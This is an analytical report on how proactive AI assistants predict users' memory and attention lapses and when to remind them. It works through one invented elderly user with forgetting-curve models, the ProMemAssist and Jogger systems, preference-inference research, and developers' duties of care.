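# What AI assistants owe users whose memory and attention lapses they can predict

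## What it means for an assistant to model a user's lapses

Many AI assistants now read their users' email, calendars and messages throughout the day, and a few see through a camera what their users see. An assistant can often work out from this material that its user is about to forget something, has overlooked something, or is likely to get something wrong. A *lapse* here is a failure to remember, notice or do something that the user would have wanted to. An assistant's running estimate of these failures is its *lapse model*. A *proactive assistant* speaks or acts without waiting for a request, so it needs a rule for when and how to act on that estimate. Choosing the rule, and deciding what the people who build and run the assistant owe its user, involves ethics as well as engineering.

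Whether something counts as a lapse depends on the user's own standards. A man who skips the gym because he would rather read has not lapsed, even if the gym was on his calendar for six o'clock.

This report uses one invented user, Ruth, as its example throughout. Ruth is 71, lives alone and has an ordinary memory for her age. She takes a blood-thinning tablet every evening, has a free trial of a streaming service that will renew at full price on Friday, and is learning Italian. Her assistant predicts that she will forget tonight's tablet, let the trial run past Friday, and fail to recall the Italian for "receipt" when she next wants it. Missing a tablet raises her risk of a clot, and taking a second one the same evening raises her risk of bleeding. Letting the trial renew would cost her a month's fee. Forgetting the word would embarrass her for a moment, and trying to recall it may help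 her learn.

### Kinds of lapse

Psychologists distinguish *retrospective memory*, which is remembering what one has already learned, such as a phone number or a guest's name, from *prospective memory*, which is remembering to carry out an intention at the right later moment. *A Review of Memory Aid Devices for an Ageing Population* (Caprani, Greaney and Porter, 2006) describes a questionnaire study of young adults, healthy older people, and people with Alzheimer's disease, whose carers answered for them. Every group rated forgotten intentions as more frequent than forgotten facts, and the carers also found them more frustrating. These ratings are impressions rather than counts, but they fit with reminders being the most common form of memory aid.

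Some intentions come with a cue, such as a friend's photograph that prompts a phone call. Others depend only on the time, so Ruth has to notice for herself that it is nine in the evening. Caprani and colleagues report that ageing seems to impair time-based intentions more. But they also report that studies of everyday life found little difference between old and young people, possibly because older people rely on notes and calendars. In the laboratory, the age gap appeared when participants were busy with a demanding task and was minimal when the task was easy. An assistant that predicted Ruth's lapses from her age would therefore do badly, because how busy she is at nine o'clock is probably a better predictor.

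Carrying out an intention also has several parts, and help with one may not help with another. In one scheme from the same review, a person has to know how reliable her memory is, make a plan, watch for the right moment, recall the task, be willing to do it, and afterwards remember having done it. With an alarm set for nine, Ruth doesn't have to watch for the time, but the alarm doesn't help her at half past nine when she can't remember whether she has taken her tablet.

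Reminders are a record of what people expect to forget. In *Analyzing and Predicting Task Reminders*, Graus, Bennett and colleagues looked at 576,080 reminders that 92,264 Americans set through Cortana, Microsoft's phone assistant, in January and February 2015. They sorted the most common tasks into types. Of these tasks, 33.0% involved going somewhere, mostly on errands, 23.8% were chores, and 21.1% were calls or messages. Eating and taking medicine together made up 2.8%. The shares are rough because the sorted tasks cover only about a fifth of all the reminders. A bigger limitation is that the data include only lapses people foresaw and guarded against, while a lapse model is most useful for the ones they don't foresee.

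*Working memory*, the small amount of information a person holds in mind during a task, fails differently. Ruth is halfway through a recipe, the phone rings, and she no longer knows whether the salt went in. Nothing here was a fact she had learned or a plan for later. Age makes little difference when someone only has to repeat a few items back, according to Caprani and colleagues, and a larger one when the person has to rework the items or switch between holding old information and taking in new. (Researchers have built smart glasses that model what their wearer still holds in working memory.)

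In other cases, the user never took in the information. If Ruth skimmed a sign-up email and missed the renewal date in its sixth paragraph, her lapse is one of attention. Sometimes she remembers her goal and is attending to it but still does the wrong thing, such as opening tomorrow's pill compartment when she means to take tonight's tablet, or writing to the wrong Anna. Psychologists call these *slips*. Email and calendars contain almost no trace of a slip until after it has happened, so an assistant has to watch the task itself to catch one.

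A prediction of any of these lapses is the product of several estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant puts the chance that Ruth still intends to take the tablet at 0.95, the chance that she has not yet taken it at 0.6, and the chance that she will then fail to remember unaided before bed at 0.3. The predicted probability of a lapse is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.17. Each estimate rests on different evidence (her past wishes, a sensor on the pill box, her record on similar evenings), and an error in any one of them makes the prediction wrong.

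### From alarms to proactive assistants

Alarms and paper lists, the old remedy, work only for lapses that a person has anticipated. By the mid-2000s companies were selling electronic aids such as Cellminder, ISAAC and NeverMiss DigiPad (Caprani et al.). Such devices are called *cognitive orthotics* when they support a weakened mental function. Autominder, a research system of the same period, fitted its reminders to what an older user had already done that day. Phone assistants such as Siri, Google Now and Cortana spread reminders to the general public, though users dictated most of them themselves. Jogger, a Microsoft prototype, tried to predict which events a person would forget. Smart glasses developed alongside these tools. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) traces them from the all-in-one devices of Google and Vuzix in 2010–2015, through separate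 camera, display and audio glasses, to the models since 2023, whose AI interprets images and sound as well as text.

AI assistants that offer unprompted help are on general sale in late 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States in September, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". The full announcement, reprinted in WebWire's *Introducing Muse*, promises unprompted suggestions and action on details that a person mentioned only once. On 29 September, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced the launch of assistants that can work on their own inside ChatGPT, and on 2 December OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include a dot catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill or spotting a clash in a volunteer rota. Missing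 either would plausibly be a lapse. Another example, noticing that a television bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, is more of a windfall, since hardly anyone intends to keep checking the price of a television they already own.

Early users' accounts are favourable. Ortiz (2026), a former sceptic, writes in *Dots opens up* that after she set up a dot and typed nothing further, she began to receive observations that "honestly amazed" her. Siegler (2026), in the investor's column *Profoundly Proactive*, describes daily prompts, including reminders to answer a message by its stated deadline. Neither writer counts the prompts that were wrong or unwelcome, so their accounts show that the products send such prompts but give very little evidence of how well they do it. The prompts depend on access, and Dots work best when connected to the user's email and calendar, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s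 new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*.

Other companies are close behind. Siegler credits Instinct, a startup, with messaging its users unasked from the start. Google's Gemini has a morning digest called the Daily Brief, and *Tune your Daily Brief* (Diaz, 2026) reported a leak in July suggesting that users would be able to adjust it. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) places Anthropic's Claude Duet in the same contest. Duet was still a research preview with a waiting list in October, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

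Glasses lag behind phones in this respect. Google and its partners began taking orders for their Intelligent Eyewear on 12 November, but the wearer starts a conversation by saying "Hey Gemini" or tapping the frame (Schenck, 2026, *Google is officially entering its 'Hey Gemini' era*). Meta said in September that Muse would reach its glasses "in the coming months" and promised a keychain-sized device, the Muse Charm, by December (Fried, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*). The closest thing to a memory aid in glasses is still being tested. Elton (2026, *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia*) watched CrossSense glasses talk a woman with early dementia through making tea in her own kitchen, telling her that the kettle had boiled and the milk was in the fridge. She had used them in about half a dozen sessions. *Smart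 Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 papers on smart glasses and lists proactive assistance under human control among seven directions for further research, which suggests that it is still unsettled.

### What an assistant can do about a predicted lapse

An assistant that expects Ruth to lapse has seven broad options. They look quite different from one case to the next.

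| Response | The tablet | The free trial | The Italian word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Trust her to remember | Let it renew | Let her search for it |
| Remind | "It's nine, time for your tablet" | "Your trial renews on Friday" | Supply the word |
| Ask | "Have you taken it yet?" | "Do you want to keep this?" | "Would you like a hint?" |
| Set a default | A nightly reminder, unless she turns it off | Cancellation on Thursday, unless she objects | No translation on screen, unless she taps for it |
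| Act | Order the next packet before this one runs out | Cancel the trial | Translate her whole sentence |
| Teach | Help her tie the tablet to brushing her teeth | Show her how to find renewal dates | Test her on the word tomorrow |
| Tell someone else | Message her daughter | Message her daughter | Report to her tutor |

Silence belongs on the list because designers choose it, and it is sometimes the right choice. An assistant can also combine responses. It may ask Ruth whether she has taken her tablet and remind her only if she answers no, which is safer than a bare reminder that could prompt a second dose. Acting on the user's behalf isn't always possible, since software can cancel a subscription but can't take a tablet for her.

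Caprani and colleagues relay a division of memory technology into compensation systems, which help the person, assurance systems, which monitor the person and report to family or carers, and assessment systems, which keep measuring how well the person's mind is working. A modern assistant can be all three at once, without anyone having decided that it should. The record of Ruth's missed tablets that improves tomorrow's reminder is also a record of her memory. Researchers have suggested that failures of prospective memory may be an early sign of Alzheimer's disease, though others dispute the tests they relied on.

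### Who owes the user what

Responsibility for these responses falls on several parties. The *developer* decides what the lapse model can estimate and how carefully to test it. The *operating company* runs the service, holds the data and sets the commercial terms. Muse and dots are each operated by the firm that developed them. Whoever provides the assistant to the user is also responsible. If Ruth's daughter installed Ruth's assistant, connected the email account and entered her own number as the contact for missed tablets, then she, rather than an engineer, made those decisions about her mother's privacy, and she owes Ruth an explanation of them. An employer may be in a similar position, since OpenAI turns dots on by default for its Enterprise customers.

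The *system's own rules* come last, and they govern what the system does when no person is watching. According to the announcement on WebWire, for example, Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, and forgets particular things on request. Calling such rules the machine's obligations is shorthand, because the people who wrote a bad rule or left it in place are to blame for it.

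Predicting Ruth's lapses gives the assistant's makers a duty to her that an alarm clock's maker does not have when she forgets to set the alarm. Their system estimates whether she will miss a particular tablet, and it can send her a message with almost no effort. People generally escape blame for harm they could not have foreseen, but a company that has built a device to foresee the harm cannot use that excuse. The duty is stronger if Ruth comes to rely on the reminders. After a month of good ones she may stop checking the pill box, and if they then end without notice, she is worse off than if they had never begun. Common law treats volunteers in roughly this way, since a bystander usually has no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts a rescue has to take reasonable care over it. The company also owes Ruth something because she opened her correspondence to it in return for help.

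One objection to basing the duty on foresight is that a company could avoid it by choosing not to predict lapses, which would reward less careful firms. In negligence law, the usual answer is to ask what someone *ought* to have foreseen. That standard seems right here for evidence the company already collects and uses, but requiring every firm to build every predictor it could would be too much.

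A harder objection is that a lapse model may produce dozens of predictions a day, most of them improbable or trivial, and an assistant that voiced them all would be unbearable, so it cannot have a duty to do that. The duty is more plausibly to have a defensible policy for handling the predictions, with stricter requirements as the possible harm grows. Under such a policy, a 0.17 chance of missing a blood thinner would get a response, but the same chance of forgetting a noun would not. Ruth also has a say, and she may prefer to miss an occasional renewal than be reminded of everything. Being able to predict her lapses gives the company a reason to help her, but how much help she gets should depend mostly on what she has agreed to, and in this case her daughter, rather than Ruth, clicked "accept".

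## Telling a lapse from a choice

Of Ruth's three predicted lapses, the Italian word is the easiest to estimate, because language-learning companies have fitted models of forgetting to millions of practice sessions. The simplest model is the *forgetting curve*, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, used this version for the language app Duolingo:

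recall probability = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time since the learner last practised the word, and h is the word's *half-life*, the time it takes for the chance of recalling it to fall to one half. If Ruth's half-life for "receipt" is four days, her chance of recalling it is 0.71 two days after practice (2^(−2/4)) and 0.25 after eight days (2^(−8/4)).

The software estimates a half-life from past answers because nobody can measure it directly. An old flashcard method, the Leitner system, amounts to starting at one day, doubling the half-life for every right answer and halving it for every wrong one. Three right answers and one wrong one would give Ruth her four days. Settles and Meeder kept the general form but estimated the size of each step from data and gave every word its own weight for difficulty. They fitted the model to nine tenths of 12.9 million practice records and tested it on the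 rest. Its predictions were off by 0.128 on average, compared with 0.235 for the Leitner system and 0.175 for guessing the overall recall rate, 0.859, every time.

That is a respectable average, but the model was poor at predicting which words a learner would miss. Given one word that a learner had recalled and one that a learner had missed, it ranked them correctly only 53.8% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Settles and Meeder attribute this partly to noise and partly to learners recalling most words. A model like this could estimate how much of her vocabulary Ruth still has but be little help in deciding which word to prompt.

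Duolingo's memory model also made mistakes that users noticed. Duolingo displayed the model's estimates as strength meters, and some months after the launch learners complained that certain words kept "decaying" however much they practised. Settles and Meeder traced the fault to the difficulty weights, which had fitted quirks in the data. They removed those weights in an experiment with 3.3 million learners, and the next-day return rate rose by 12%, though that measures engagement rather than memory. Learners could object only because they could see the estimates, and most models that predict lapses don't show their estimates to the people they describe.

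Newer models don't use the simple exponential, in which the chance of recall halves every fixed number of days. In Schill's *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition* (2026), forgetting slows down the longer a memory has survived. Schill used a public collection of 10,000 people's flashcard records to compare SBD, a model with seven parameters, with FSRS-7, the leading open-source model, which has 34. Once fitted to the individual user, both models ranked recalled cards above forgotten ones about three quarters of the time. Both were also well *calibrated*, meaning that people recalled about 70% of the cards given a 70% chance of recall. *Evaluation metrics for spaced-repetition schedulers in R* describes the usual check for calibration, which groups reviews by interval, number of reviews and number of past failures, then compares predicted with observed recall in each group. The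 typical gap was just under 6 percentage points for both models.

Schill warns against reading too much into such scores. Flashcard records cover only the intervals that earlier software chose, and the test data come from the same narrow range, so a good score can't show how a model will do on intervals nobody has tried. The problem is worse for a reminder system. If Ruth's assistant reminds her about her tablet every evening, it never observes an evening without a reminder, so it can only guess how often she would forget unaided. It could find out by sometimes skipping the reminder. That would be fine for vocabulary if she agreed to it, but it would be hard to defend for a blood thinner.

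### Working memory as a camera sees it

Working memory lasts for seconds rather than days, so it needs a different kind of model. *ProMemAssist* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for prototype smart glasses at Meta. Every second, the glasses send pictures and sound to a laptop, where software names the objects in view and transcribes speech. Each object or remark becomes a memory item. The model holds at most seven items and groups related ones into up to four episodes, each with a short summary such as "setting up a dinner table with guests". Both limits come from well-known estimates of human capacity.

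Every item has three scores between 0 and 1. Recency is 1 − t/30, where t is the number of seconds since the glasses last registered the item, so it reaches zero after half a minute. Relevance measures how close the item is in meaning to the current episodes, and a language model rates importance. When an eighth item arrives, the model drops whichever of the seven has the lowest displacement score:

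displacement score = 0.3 × recency + 0.4 × relevance + 0.3 × importance

Suppose that Ruth, wearing the glasses while she cooks, put the salt down 15 seconds ago and has just glanced at a magazine. In this invented example, the salt's scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 combine to 0.56, and the magazine's scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 combine to 0.34. The model therefore predicts that she will forget the magazine first, even though she saw it more recently.

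A language model then proposes things to say, and a second formula decides whether to say them:

utility = (0.6 × importance + 0.4 × relevance) − (displacement cost + interference cost)

The displacement cost is the score of the item that the message would push out. The interference cost is higher when the message has little to do with what the wearer has just heard. Above 0.75, the glasses speak at once. Between 0 and 0.75 they hold the message and reconsider it later, and at 0 or below they discard it. Since the first bracket can't exceed 1, a message gets through immediately only if the two costs add up to less than 0.25. If the weakest item in Ruth's full memory is the magazine at 0.34, even a perfectly important and relevant message has to wait. Pu and colleagues accept that urgent messages may need to override the rule. (How to weigh a reminder against the interruption is a question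 in its own right.)

Twelve research engineers and scientists, with an average age of 36, tested ProMemAssist while doing tabletop tasks such as laying a table and packing for a trip, as an experimenter interjected remarks. Each person did two tasks with ProMemAssist and two with a comparison system, in which a language model received the same observations and decided when to speak. ProMemAssist generated 218 messages, delivering 130 at once, deferring 31 and discarding 57. The comparison system delivered 332. Participants responded positively to 32 of ProMemAssist's delivered messages (24.6%) and to 31 of the other system's (9.3%). The two systems therefore delivered almost the same number of welcome messages, but ProMemAssist delivered about 200 fewer that drew no positive response.

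Participants also reported less frustration with ProMemAssist, at 2.32 on a seven-point scale against 3.14 (p = 0.043). This was the only significant difference among ten survey questions, and with that many questions, one such result could easily be due to chance. Ratings of timing and helpfulness did not differ significantly.

The paper reports no test of what the participants remembered. Pu and colleagues also didn't define in advance which messages would be helpful, because people could do the tasks in several valid ways. The study therefore supports a claim about which messages people welcomed, but it doesn't show whether the seven items in the software resembled anything the wearer had in mind. The glasses infer memory from what the camera and microphone pick up, so they can't detect that Ruth is thinking about her sister while she looks at the salt. The system also sometimes stored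 the experimenter's actions as the wearer's. A more direct test would be to stop people at random moments, ask what they had in mind, and compare their answers with the software's list. Pu and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and don't claim that it reproduces human memory.

### One missed action, several explanations

Flashcard software stores the right answer, and its designers can safely assume that the learner wants to give it. Other assistants lack these advantages. Suppose Ruth told a friend on Monday that she would cancel her free trial, and by Friday she hasn't. She may have forgotten, she may have started a series and decided to keep the service, or she may be putting it off because she hates cancellation pages. In any of these cases, she may also not want an assistant reminding her about money at all. If she has forgotten but doesn't want reminders, the assistant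 should say nothing, even though she has lapsed.

The missed cancellation doesn't help the assistant choose between these explanations, because Ruth would fail to cancel under any of them. In an example with just two explanations and invented numbers, the assistant thinks before Friday that there is a 60% chance Ruth will forget and a 40% chance she will decide to keep the service. She doesn't cancel in either case, so the chances are the same after Friday. To tell the two apart, the assistant needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. If she watched the service on four evenings that week, which the assistant thinks is 80% likely for someone who wants to keep it and 30% likely for someone who forgot, the weights become 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for keeping it and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for forgetting. The chance that she chose to keep it is now 0.32 out of 0.50, or 64%.

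Forgetting, a change of mind and reluctance also interrupt an intention at different points. Hou (2016), in *Coping with Prospective Memory Failures*, a draft book on designing reminders, describes four stages: forming the intention, retaining it, starting to act on it at the right moment, and carrying it out. Forgetting mostly happens at the third stage. People who change their minds drop the intention at the second, and people who are reluctant keep it but don't carry it out.

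A lapse can be hard to tell from a choice because motivation affects memory. Hou cites a study in which mothers gave young children things to remember over two weeks. When the delay was short, even two-year-olds remembered about 80% of the tasks that interested them, such as giving a reminder to buy candy. If wanting to do something helps people remember it, some of Ruth's forgetting may come partly from reluctance, and a long record of missed Italian lessons could be a sign of poor memory or of fading interest in Italian.

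A rough test is to imagine telling Ruth the fact without trying to persuade her. If she would say "Oh, thank you" and cancel the trial, she has lapsed. If she would say "I know", either she has chosen or something is stopping her that a reminder won't fix. The test also works for slips, since someone about to open the wrong pill compartment will correct herself as soon as she notices. It works less well for temptation, because someone who means to study at seven but watches television instead may know what she is doing and still regret it by bedtime.

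### Inferring what a fallible person wants

Programs that learn preferences from behaviour usually assume that people choose what they like best, apart from some random noise. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out that this assumption fails when people make systematic mistakes, such as giving in to temptation, and they try to model such mistakes in software. Without that correction, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit looks like someone who likes smoking, and a program could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what this person values. Similarly, a lapse model could predict every missed lesson without showing whether the user wanted to attend.

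Their program infers a person's likes, beliefs about the world and degree of impatience together from their actions. It considers many combinations of these and calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each. In one scenario, a person sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A liking for doughnuts alone doesn't explain the route, since another doughnut shop was nearer, and a liking for the café alone doesn't explain the stop. An impatient person who didn't foresee the temptation would take this route and still go in.

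In another scenario, the person eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, taking a long detour that avoids the second doughnut shop. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that the person really preferred the café, while a version that left out temptation favoured doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% chose the café. Evans and colleagues treat the agreement as support for their approach, and it does show that people don't simply count choices. But 54%, with a margin of 7 points either way, is close to an even split. The diner was also fictional, so there was no true preference against which to check the program or the judges. The experiment shows most clearly that a few observations can leave sensible observers divided. The model also covered only false beliefs and impatience, and would need another component for forgetting.

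Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more data alone can't separate lapses from choices. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's errors. Only the actions are visible, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same actions. Suppose Ruth takes her tablet on nine evenings out of ten. The obvious reading is that she wants to take it every evening and occasionally forgets. But the record fits equally well if she wants to take it on exactly those nine evenings and carries out her plan perfectly, or if she wants never to take it and fails nine times out of ten.

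The last two readings are absurd, but the paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't exclude them. "She wants whatever she does" is about as short as a description can be, because it needs only a list of her actions. The sensible reading is longer because it has to specify when and how badly her memory fails. The perverse reading, in which Ruth wants the opposite and always gets it wrong, is about as simple as the sensible one, because the two descriptions differ only in two reversed signs. More years of Ruth's data wouldn't help, since the result holds even if the observer can predict the person perfectly.

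People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, which no amount of observation could have supplied. An assistant needs these assumptions too, such as "people on blood thinners generally want to avoid clots" and "what Ruth said when she was calm counts for more than what she did in a hurry." With these assumptions, a company can still build a lapse model, but it can't defend its list of Ruth's lapses by showing that its predictions are accurate. It ought to be able to say which assumptions it made on her behalf.

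Some researchers are more optimistic about inferring preferences from particular kinds of decision. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who repeatedly choose between two options without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences consist of how they trade one kind of mistake against another. It finds that uncertain choices reveal more than easy ones. If Ruth knows that she hasn't taken her tablet, she takes it, and an observer learns little. If she is only fairly sure, her choice begins to show whether she worries more about missing a dose or about taking two. Under certain conditions, the method recovers the exact trade-off even for people who don't decide optimally. But it still depends on a useful assumption, because it fixes in advance the form that preferences can take.

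The broadest reply is that people use their limited attention and memory sensibly, taking shortcuts that lead to a pattern of errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest building this idea, called *resource rationality*, into software as a starting assumption, and think it may avoid the problem that defeats simplicity. The assumption rules out a Ruth who tries to avoid her tablets and fails nine times out of ten, because her failures don't save any attention or memory. It also makes some lapses more believable than others. A busy person might well forget the tablet during a long phone call, but leaving it untouched through a quiet evening, with the box in front of her, looks more like a decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also give more weight to choices that people make after longer thought.

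Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this reply. They thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection seems weaker against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who use the idea to narrow down the mistakes people are likely to make and needn't make any claim about evolution. The first still applies. If Ruth repeatedly forgets her tablets, an assistant that assumes she uses her memory sensibly might conclude that she doesn't much care about them, which could be badly wrong if her memory were starting to fail. Resource rationality is a good normative assumption when a person's memory and circumstances are ordinary, but the assistant should check it against what the user says.

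### Asking, recording and calibrating

The obvious way to tell forgetting from a change of mind is to ask, "Do you want to keep this?" Asking also alerts Ruth to the renewal, which is helpful on Thursday but prevents the assistant from learning whether she would have remembered. And her answer may not report a decision she had already made. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people often construct preferences from their reasons and values when a choice comes up, so Ruth may have neither forgotten the trial nor changed her mind, but never fully decided whether to keep it.

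*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models a user who turns down a proposal because it is worth little or because it is too much trouble to assess. The chance of acceptance depends on the gain minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change. In the paper's illustration, a change of size d brings a gain of d and a penalty of d²/2. A change of size 1 has a net value of 0.5, and the user accepts it 62% of the time. A change of size 3 offers three times the gain, but its net value is −1.5 and acceptance falls to 18%. So if Ruth says no to "Shall I move your subscriptions to a cheaper bundle?", the assistant shouldn't conclude that she likes paying for them separately. "Cancel this one before Friday?" is easier to answer, so a no is better evidence of what she wants. Zhu and colleagues also show that the proposals that reveal most about a user's limits are ones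 the user will probably reject. They tested this only in simulations, and a real user might lose patience with an assistant that kept making offers just to learn from the refusals.

The second remedy is to record an intention when the user forms it. On the day she signs up, Ruth could tell the assistant to cancel on Thursday unless she is still watching, and to remind her once. The assistant could then compare her later behaviour with that instruction, and treat a missed cancellation as a choice if she is still watching. The instruction also settles whether she wants a reminder. It is much better evidence than a remark in an email like "I should really cancel that", which people often write without intending to do anything. Ruth has to make the entry herself, though, because an entry made by her daughter would record what her daughter wants.

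Records go out of date, though. A note from Monday shows what Ruth wanted that day, and an assistant that enforced it on Friday would be putting her earlier wishes ahead of her current ones. An entry should therefore be easy to cancel and should expire unless someone renews it. Recording also requires foresight, so it doesn't help with the renewal date that Ruth never noticed in the sign-up email.

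For lapses like that one, the assistant has only its estimates, and the third remedy is to act on them only if they are calibrated. They have to be calibrated against what users intended as well as what they did. Suppose an assistant gives each of 100 free trials a 0.6 chance of going uncancelled, and 60 of them do. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated as predictions of behaviour. But if 25 of those 60 people meant to keep the service, only 35 people lapsed, and the estimate for a lapse should have been 0.35. The company can't find this error in its logs, because they record cancellations and renewals but not intentions. To correct it, the company has to ask a sample of users afterwards whether they meant to let the trial renew, and calibrate the estimates against their answers.

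Calibration isn't sufficient either. An app that gave every Duolingo word the same 0.859 chance of recall would be right on average but useless for choosing which words to practise. Estimates can be accurate across a million users and still be wrong for Ruth, who may be much better than most people at remembering tablets and much worse at remembering fees.

The remedies work best together. A recorded intention is the strongest starting point for anything that matters, but a short question is worth asking when the record is old or her recent behaviour conflicts with it. If the assistant has only an estimate to go on, it needs much more confidence to treat the matter as settled than to ask her.

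Repeated replies of "I know" are an early sign that an assistant is mistaking choices for lapses, but many systems would miss it. Five of the 12 people who tried ProMemAssist felt they had little control over it, often because they couldn't give it feedback. A single "dismiss" button is only slightly better, since Ruth would press it whether she had already cancelled, had decided to keep the service, was putting the job off or wanted no more messages about money. Separate buttons for those four answers would take her no longer to use, and the assistant would learn which one applied, which it can't tell from her behaviour.

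## Deciding whether a reminder is worth the interruption

A correct prediction that Ruth has forgotten something doesn't settle whether to tell her, because every message takes some of her attention and many would do her little good. Jogger, the Microsoft prototype that tried to predict which events a person would forget, had an explicit rule for this decision. Kamar and Horvitz (2011), in *Jogger*, had it calculate the *expected value of reminding*, which is the expected benefit of a reminder minus the cost of the interruption:

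expected value of reminding = p(would do it) × [p(forgotten) × loss if forgotten + p(details forgotten) × loss from missing details] − cost of interruption

The term p(would do it) is the chance that the person would do the task if she remembered it. If Ruth has probably changed her mind, this number is low and a reminder is worth little. The bracket covers two states of memory, one in which she has forgotten the task and one in which she remembers it but is unsure of a detail such as the place or time. If she remembers everything, a reminder brings no benefit, so that state adds nothing to the sum. Jogger sends the reminder only if the result is above zero.

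Jogger dealt with meetings, so take an invented appointment as an example. Ruth has a blood test at eleven. There is a 0.9 chance that she would go if she remembered, a 0.2 chance that she has forgotten the test, and a 0.1 chance that she has forgotten that the clinic has moved. Missing the test would do her 100 points of harm, arriving late would do 20, and the interruption does 5. The value of reminding her is 0.9 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) − 5 = 14.8, so Jogger would remind her. If the clinic's letter has been on her fridge all week, the chances that she has forgotten the test and the move might fall to 0.02 and 0.03. The value is then 0.9 × (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 20) − 5 = −2.66, so Jogger would not remind her, even though she might still miss the test.

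The same arithmetic explains why Ruth's three predicted lapses deserve different treatment. The chances in the table come from the earlier examples and already account for whether she wants to do each thing. The losses are invented, and each interruption again subtracts 5 points.

| Predicted lapse | Chance of a lapse | Loss | Value of reminding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight's tablet | 0.17 | 100 | 12.0 |
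| Free trial, before the assistant checks her viewing | 0.60 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Free trial, after four evenings of viewing | 0.36 | 12 | −0.7 |
| The Italian for "receipt", eight days after practice | 0.75 | 2 | −3.5 |

She is more than four times as likely to forget the word as the tablet, but only the tablet is clearly worth a reminder. The decision about the free trial is close, and evidence that she may want to keep the service is enough to reverse it.

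To get the numbers for their formula, Kamar and Horvitz had users label each meeting in several months of their own calendars with whether they would attend, how important it was, and whether they would forget it or its details. The software learned to predict those labels from facts such as the day, the organiser and whether the meeting recurred. Users also put a price on each minute of lateness and on missing a meeting, for high, medium and low priorities. The cost of interruption came from two earlier Microsoft systems. One monitored what the user was doing at the computer, and the other estimated how interruptible the user would be during a meeting.

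This makes the rule easy to challenge, which is an advantage over a language model's unexplained judgement about when to speak. If Ruth complains about a reminder, someone can check whether the software overestimated her chance of forgetting or underestimated the cost of interrupting her. The labels are a weak point because they record what people *thought* they would forget, so Jogger would tend to underestimate the chance of lapses they don't expect.

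### What the rule leaves out

Jogger's formula assumes a reminder prevents the whole loss, but Ruth might hear the reminder, decide to leave in ten minutes and forget again. If a reminder works half the time, its expected benefit in the blood-test example falls from 19.8 points to 9.9, and its value falls from 14.8 to 4.9. If it works less than about a quarter of the time, it isn't worth sending.

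The formula also treats a reminder as harmless to someone who hasn't forgotten. That is fine for a blood test, but someone reminded about a tablet may take it twice. In the earlier example, there was a 0.4 chance that Ruth had already taken hers. Suppose that "time for your tablet" would then have a 5% chance of prompting a second dose, and that a second dose counts as a loss of 150. The expected harm is 0.4 × 0.05 × 150, or 3 points, which reduces the value of reminding her from 12 to 9. The reminder is still worth sending, but an assistant should hold back a bare reminder on weaker evidence that she has taken the tablet than Jogger's rule would require.

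A reminder can be worth sending now but worth more later. Suppose Ruth is on the phone to her sister at nine, when an interruption would cost 12 points. The reminder's value is 17 − 12 = 5, so under the basic rule the assistant sends it. But if the call ends by twenty past, the interruption will cost only 2 points and the reminder will be worth 15, since the tablet will do as much good then. A better rule is to compare speaking now with speaking at each later moment when the reminder would still be useful, allowing for the risk that no better moment comes. Kamar and Horvitz extended Jogger to reason about timing, live traffic and the user's location.

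A bigger omission is the way annoyance builds up. The formula judges each reminder separately and subtracts the same amount for the twentieth message of the day as for the first. Suppose an assistant has ten reminders for Ruth, each with an expected benefit of 8 points. If each causes 5 points of annoyance, all ten are worth sending. But if the first causes 5 points and each one after that causes a point more than the last, the ten bring her 80 points of benefit and 95 of annoyance, so she would have been better off with none. The best number would be three or four. The amount subtracted therefore has to depend on what the assistant has already said that day, including messages about unrelated things.

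Ruth can also turn reminders off, and then she loses the important ones along with the trivial ones. If her nightly tablet reminder is worth 12 points, a year of them is worth about 4,400. A trivial message that adds even a one-in-a-thousand chance that she turns everything off therefore has a hidden cost of 4.4 points, which nearly doubles the 5 points for the interruption. The total of 9.4 points is more than the 8 that each of the ten invented reminders would bring, so none of them would be worth sending. An assistant could reduce this cost by letting her silence one kind of reminder at a time. (The formula also has no term for what months of reminders might do to Ruth's ability to remember unaided.)

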